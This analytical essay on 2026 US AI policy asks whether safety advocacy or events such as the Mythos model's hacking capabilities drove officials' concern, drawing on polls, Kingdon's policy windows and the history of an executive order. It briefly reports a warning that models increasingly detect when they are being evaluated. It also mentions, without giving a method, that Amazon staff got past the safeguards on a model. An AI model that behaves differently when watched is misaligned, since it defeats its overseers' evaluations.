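Industry leaders then issued warnings. Amodei wrote in September that companies had to improve their models more slowly, and that each should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, but added that slowing did not mean stopping. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) collects these statements along with one from Dan Selsam, who works on making OpenAI's models more capable. Selsam warned that models increasingly detect when people are watching them, so that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them".

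In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", in a dispute that Fortune (2025) covered. In September 2026, he told Amodei and Altman to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" to slow down. The challenge is reasonable, because a company that thinks its next model is too dangerous can decline to build it. The companies reply that a rival would then build it instead. That may be true, but a company that wanted rules to burden its rivals would make the same argument.

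The theory that companies seek regulatory capture fits Anthropic better than it fits Elon Musk. In May 2026 Musk, who runs a competing AI company, telephoned Trump to argue against a mild order on testing new models. Four months later he responded to Amodei's essay with "Dario is right." A short post is limited evidence, and Musk has warned about AI for years while also building it. He also had a commercial interest in Anthropic, which *Fortune* reported was renting a data centre from him by early May. But the rental began before he called Trump, so the hacking incidents are a likelier reason why he sounded so different in September.

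### Kingdon's policy windows

*Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), by the political scientist John Kingdon, suggests how both sides could be partly right. Between 1976 and 1979, Kingdon conducted 247 interviews with people in and around the federal government, asking which health and transport issues had officials' attention and why. He concluded that three processes run more or less independently. Officials notice problems, often because of a disaster or a worrying statistic. Specialists develop proposals for years, whether or not anyone has asked for them. Elections and shifts in the national mood change what is politically possible. Occasionally the three coincide and open a "policy window", which may close within weeks. Someone with a proposal ready can then present it as the solution to the problem officials are worried about.

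Kingdon also found that the president, members of Congress and other prominent people mostly determine which problems get attention, while academics, staff and other specialists have more say over which solutions are considered. On that account, an advocacy group would seldom make officials worry about AI, but it might well supply the wording, experts and bill once they were worried. Jason Green-Lowe made nearly the same argument to donors when the Center for AI Policy was running out of money.

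The theory is sensible but hard to refute, because almost every law follows some event and resembles some earlier proposal. Crediting the advocates in particular requires showing that officials adopted the advocates' proposal and not somebody else's.

### Whether concern followed the money

If donors created the concern, it should have grown as their spending grew. Since 2021, the Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked American adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally excited and concerned.

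| Survey | Adults surveyed | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 10,260 | 37% |
| December 2022 | 11,004 | 38% |
| July–August 2023 | 11,201 | 52% |
| August 2024 | 5,410 | 51% |
| June 2025 | 5,023 | 50% |

The timing counts against the theory that concern follows money. Nearly all of the change in concern came in the eight months after ChatGPT's release, although EA donors had been funding work on AI risk for years before that. Concern then stayed flat for almost two years, while Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) increased its revenue tenfold and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) received $13 million in grants.

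Pew's surveys do not rule out some influence by advocates, because the eight months they covered included the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause and the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. Both got enormous coverage for very little money. The surveys cannot separate the effect of those warnings from the effect of millions of people trying a chatbot. They also asked about AI in daily life rather than about catastrophe.

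The importance voters attach to AI changed later. AI ranked 29th among 39 issues in Blue Rose Research polling reported in June 2026, and 22nd in September, according to figures from the pollster David Shor that Hashim and colleagues cite. The hacking incidents and a great deal of election advertising both happened in between. Little of the advertising mentioned AI, so the incidents are the likelier cause, provided the two lists of issues were comparable.

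### What the public worries about

On the whole, the public's worries about AI are not the ones the advocacy groups stress, which suggests that people have not absorbed the groups' message. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI, below job losses and damage to human relationships. This finding is more credible because the foundation would presumably have preferred the opposite result. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) lists jobs, education, children's mental health and nearby data centres as the common worries. It also reports that many religious Christians suspect AI is a kind of false god, a concern that does not seem to come from advocacy funded by EA donors.

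People can believe a warning about AI without ranking it as their top concern. In a *Politico* poll from September 2026, 63% of respondents saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and 17% of Trump voters and 17% of Harris voters thought it almost certain. Most news reports on that year's polls omitted sample sizes, so the polls' margins of error are unknown.

| Poll | Published | People asked | Subject of the question | Result |
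|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | 22 May 2026 | Republican voters, number not reported | Government testing of AI models for safety before release | 79% in favour |
| Future of Life Institute | 22 May 2026 | Republican voters, number not reported | Government power to block models that pose a national security threat | 87% in favour |
| *Politico* | 16 September 2026 | Americans, number not reported | The risk that AI "will destroy humanity" | 63% said at least moderate |
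| Poll cited by Hashim and colleagues | September 2026 | Voters, number not reported | Slowing AI to make it safe, "even if that means China gets ahead of us" | 60% agreed |
| David Shor | September 2026 | Number not reported | The chance that AI will cause mass unemployment | 80% said somewhat or very likely |

The wording of the questions matters a good deal. Few people will say that the government should be powerless against a national security threat, and the Future of Life Institute, which wants the government to have such power, paid for that question. The question about slowing down is more informative because it includes a drawback. Even so, respondents give up nothing by answering, and a voter who has never thought about extinction may pick "moderate" as the safe middle option.

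Advocates seem to have spread the idea that AI could end humanity, which few people would have thought of on their own, although films had raised it earlier. They have been much less successful in making it the public's main concern. The public appears to influence the groups' priorities, rather than the reverse. For example, the safety groups fought the ban on state laws with arguments about children and performers. The Future of Life Institute's later declaration of AI principles, which labour unions and a conservative think tank signed, covers keeping humans in charge and holding companies accountable. Some of the videos the groups sponsor leave out the worst forecasts.

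These polls measure voters' opinions, so they can't show why an official is worried. Most people had probably never heard of Mythos when it alarmed the Treasury secretary. Trump called the danger a hoax in the same week that *Politico* published its 63% figure. Some Republicans in close races did move towards the public's view. Mike Rogers, the party's Senate candidate in Michigan, said that "we must slow down development of AI". A candidate who says this in September of an election year may be worried about AI or only about winning. What officials said in private and whom they had just spoken to are better evidence of why they were worried.

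### Whether the attacks reduced concern

If concern depended on trust in the groups, discrediting them should have reduced it. Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reports that anti-AI sentiment seems to have grown after the administration began its campaign. She cites the 63% figure from *Politico*'s poll but gives no earlier figure for comparison. *Politico* published the poll on 16 September, two days after Trump spoke to Huang, so the pollsters must have done most or all of their interviews before voters could have heard much about effective altruism. The poll therefore does not show whether the campaign raised or lowered concern.

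To measure that effect, a pollster would need to repeat the question in the same words. Better still, the pollster could tell a random half of respondents who funds the groups and compare the two halves' answers. Even a clear fall would be ambiguous, because people sometimes stop believing a true warning when they come to dislike the person giving it. Steady numbers might only mean that most voters had never heard of the groups.

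### How the White House came to its framework

The best test of whether advocacy caused official concern is whether officials who disliked the safety movement still acted on the same concerns. If advocacy was the cause, those officials should have been the least likely to become concerned.

The Trump administration revoked Biden's executive order on AI on its first day. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. Early in 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which effectively blacklisted the company. Yet Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that by May the White House was considering a formal government role in vetting new models before release.

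After a White House briefing on the latest models, Vance held a call in April with the heads of the largest AI companies. *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* (Ramkumar, Schwartz and Andrews, 2026) reports that he was alarmed about cyberattacks on small-town banks, hospitals and water plants. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, warned bank executives about Anthropic's Mythos model. On 17 April he and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, met Anthropic's Amodei, even though the government was fighting the company in court (Axios, *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw*, 2026). *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bessent was complaining privately that the response was too slow. That he complained in private suggests his concern was not just for show.

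These officials were worried about hacking. None of the accounts describes them discussing extinction or loss of control, and the eventual order covers only "advanced cyber capabilities".

The resulting draft order was mild. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes it from a leaked copy. The National Security Agency would use classified tests to decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could choose to give the government access up to 90 days before release, so it could find and fix vulnerabilities. The draft expressly ruled out mandatory licensing.

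Trump was due to sign the AI executive order on 21 May. Between the previous evening and that morning he spoke to Sacks, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, and the White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start. *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (Axios, 2026) quotes a source who said the order was "just something doomers wanted". The remark was wrong about who was behind the order, because Bessent also wanted it and Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated support.

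On 2 June Trump signed a revised version, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which sets a 30-day limit and keeps participation voluntary. Nine days later Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told Bessent that Amazon staff had found a way round the safeguards on Fable, another Anthropic model. He stressed that other companies' models worried him too (Fortune, 2026). The Commerce Department soon imposed export controls on Anthropic, which led to Fable and Mythos being taken down. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) argues that this amounted to a licensing regime, about a week after the president had signed an order disclaiming one.

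### Where the advocates come in

The sequence strongly supports the view that events, rather than advocacy, caused official concern. One model changed the views of several of these officials within weeks, after years of advocacy had failed to do so. The groups' visible contributions came late. Brad Carson of ARI called the change "a promising step", but only after it had happened. More than 60 Trump supporters, including Steve Bannon, signed a letter organised by the conservative group Humans First that asked for mandatory tests. The letter appeared in the week of the planned signing, when officials had already been negotiating the text for weeks.

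Sacks's side has one good reply, which is that the news came from Anthropic. A company without its EA background might have released Mythos without warning, and officials would have had nothing to be alarmed about until somebody used it. The movement could have influenced the government this way, although its donors would have been influencing a company's culture rather than lobbying. That influence probably affected when officials became alarmed more than whether they did. Kahn notes that OpenAI soon had a model, GPT-5.5, that came close to Mythos in tests by OpenAI and by Britain's AI Security Institute. The British result is hard to attribute to Anthropic's marketing.

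Kingdon's theory also fits, but the people with a solution ready were mostly outside the advocacy groups. The Commerce Department's testing centre already had voluntary agreements with developers, and the draft order built on them. Frazier and Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in Trump's White House, had proposed a similar period for the government to "kick the tires" of new models. The history of the 2023 order suggests that advocates can claim only a modest share of the credit for that centre. A list of who gave the April briefing and whose material they used would show whether the groups had a larger part.

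The groups failed to influence what came next. The administration met its 1 August deadline for the framework but would not disclose the contents or who had seen them (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). In early September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked for its release in a letter (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). It was still secret on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). By comparison, Jassy raised his concern on a call about something else and was speaking to the Treasury secretary the same day.

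Advocacy groups may have had more influence at the end of the month, when six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia, signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the White House, promising stronger internal controls and independent audits. Two weeks earlier, ARI and its allies had asked Senate leaders to make independent audits mandatory. This is the best example in the dispute of the process Kingdon described, because the incidents created demand for a response and several groups had already been promoting audits. But the House's frontier AI bill had included outside verification since June, so the White House could have got the idea elsewhere. The companies also got the version they would have preferred. Trump called the commitments "morally binding", and nobody announced a way to enforce them.

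Officials who were concerned about AI did not necessarily want to regulate it. Vance, who had been alarmed in April, said in September that anyone building Frankenstein should stop and not come to the government asking for rules. By November, staff at the testing centre were reporting informally to a White House office. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) says this raised concerns about the centre's independence.

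### The same tests for industry

Trump opposed AI regulation before the industry's donors rallied to that position. He promised to cancel Biden's order in December 2023, months before Sacks raised money for him or Musk endorsed him, and well before Leading the Future existed. This timing counts against many advocates' belief that the industry's money bought official optimism about AI, just as timing counts against Sacks's opposite theory.

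Trump's reasons match the industry's. Sacks warned him that voluntary vetting could turn into licensing and slow American companies down, and on the day he pulled the order Trump said he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China. This match is closer than any between the safety groups' priorities and the public's. But it is weaker evidence of industry influence than it seems, because Trump was talking about competition with China long before anyone in Washington was discussing frontier AI.

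Populists in his own party attacked the technology companies all year, but he remained optimistic. Like the attack on effective altruism, this is weak evidence, because he may have held his view for reasons unrelated to the companies' reputation.

The two sides differ more on whether their views reached officials who distrusted them. Concern about AI spread to people who despised the safety movement, but optimism has not spread in the same way to Republicans who dislike the technology industry, such as Josh Hawley. This suggests that optimism depends more on trust in the companies. But Trump does not simply repeat what AI companies tell him. When the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Musk's company all called for slower development in September, he rejected the idea. He was closer to the chief executives of Nvidia and Microsoft, who were trying to promote a more positive message.

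The events of May are much better evidence of industry influence than any of this. Trump had invited executives to a signing ceremony and some were already on their way, so he evidently meant to sign. After the calls, he did not. Semafor reports that the industry's side also had allies at the National Economic Council and on Vance's staff. One source told Axios that the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation", but he presumably already did when he planned the ceremony, so that does not by itself explain why he changed his mind. There is no comparable evidence of influence for any advocacy group in this dispute.

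It is also possible to measure what the calls achieved, because both versions of the order are known. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credits Sacks with the voluntary terms, the ban on licensing and the shorter window. The leaked May draft already contained the first two, so he either won them earlier or only prevented others from removing them. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, finds two notable differences between the texts. The signed order added the commerce secretary to the officials whom the agencies must consult, and it cut the government's access from 90 days to 30. Some industry officials had wanted 14, so they got most of the reduction they had asked for:

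(90 − 30) / (90 − 14) = 60 / 76 ≈ 0.79

A score of 79% would be excellent for any lobbyist, but it excludes the companies that had been content with 90 days. The calls delayed the order by twelve days and shortened the testing period by 60 days, though testing was voluntary in both versions.
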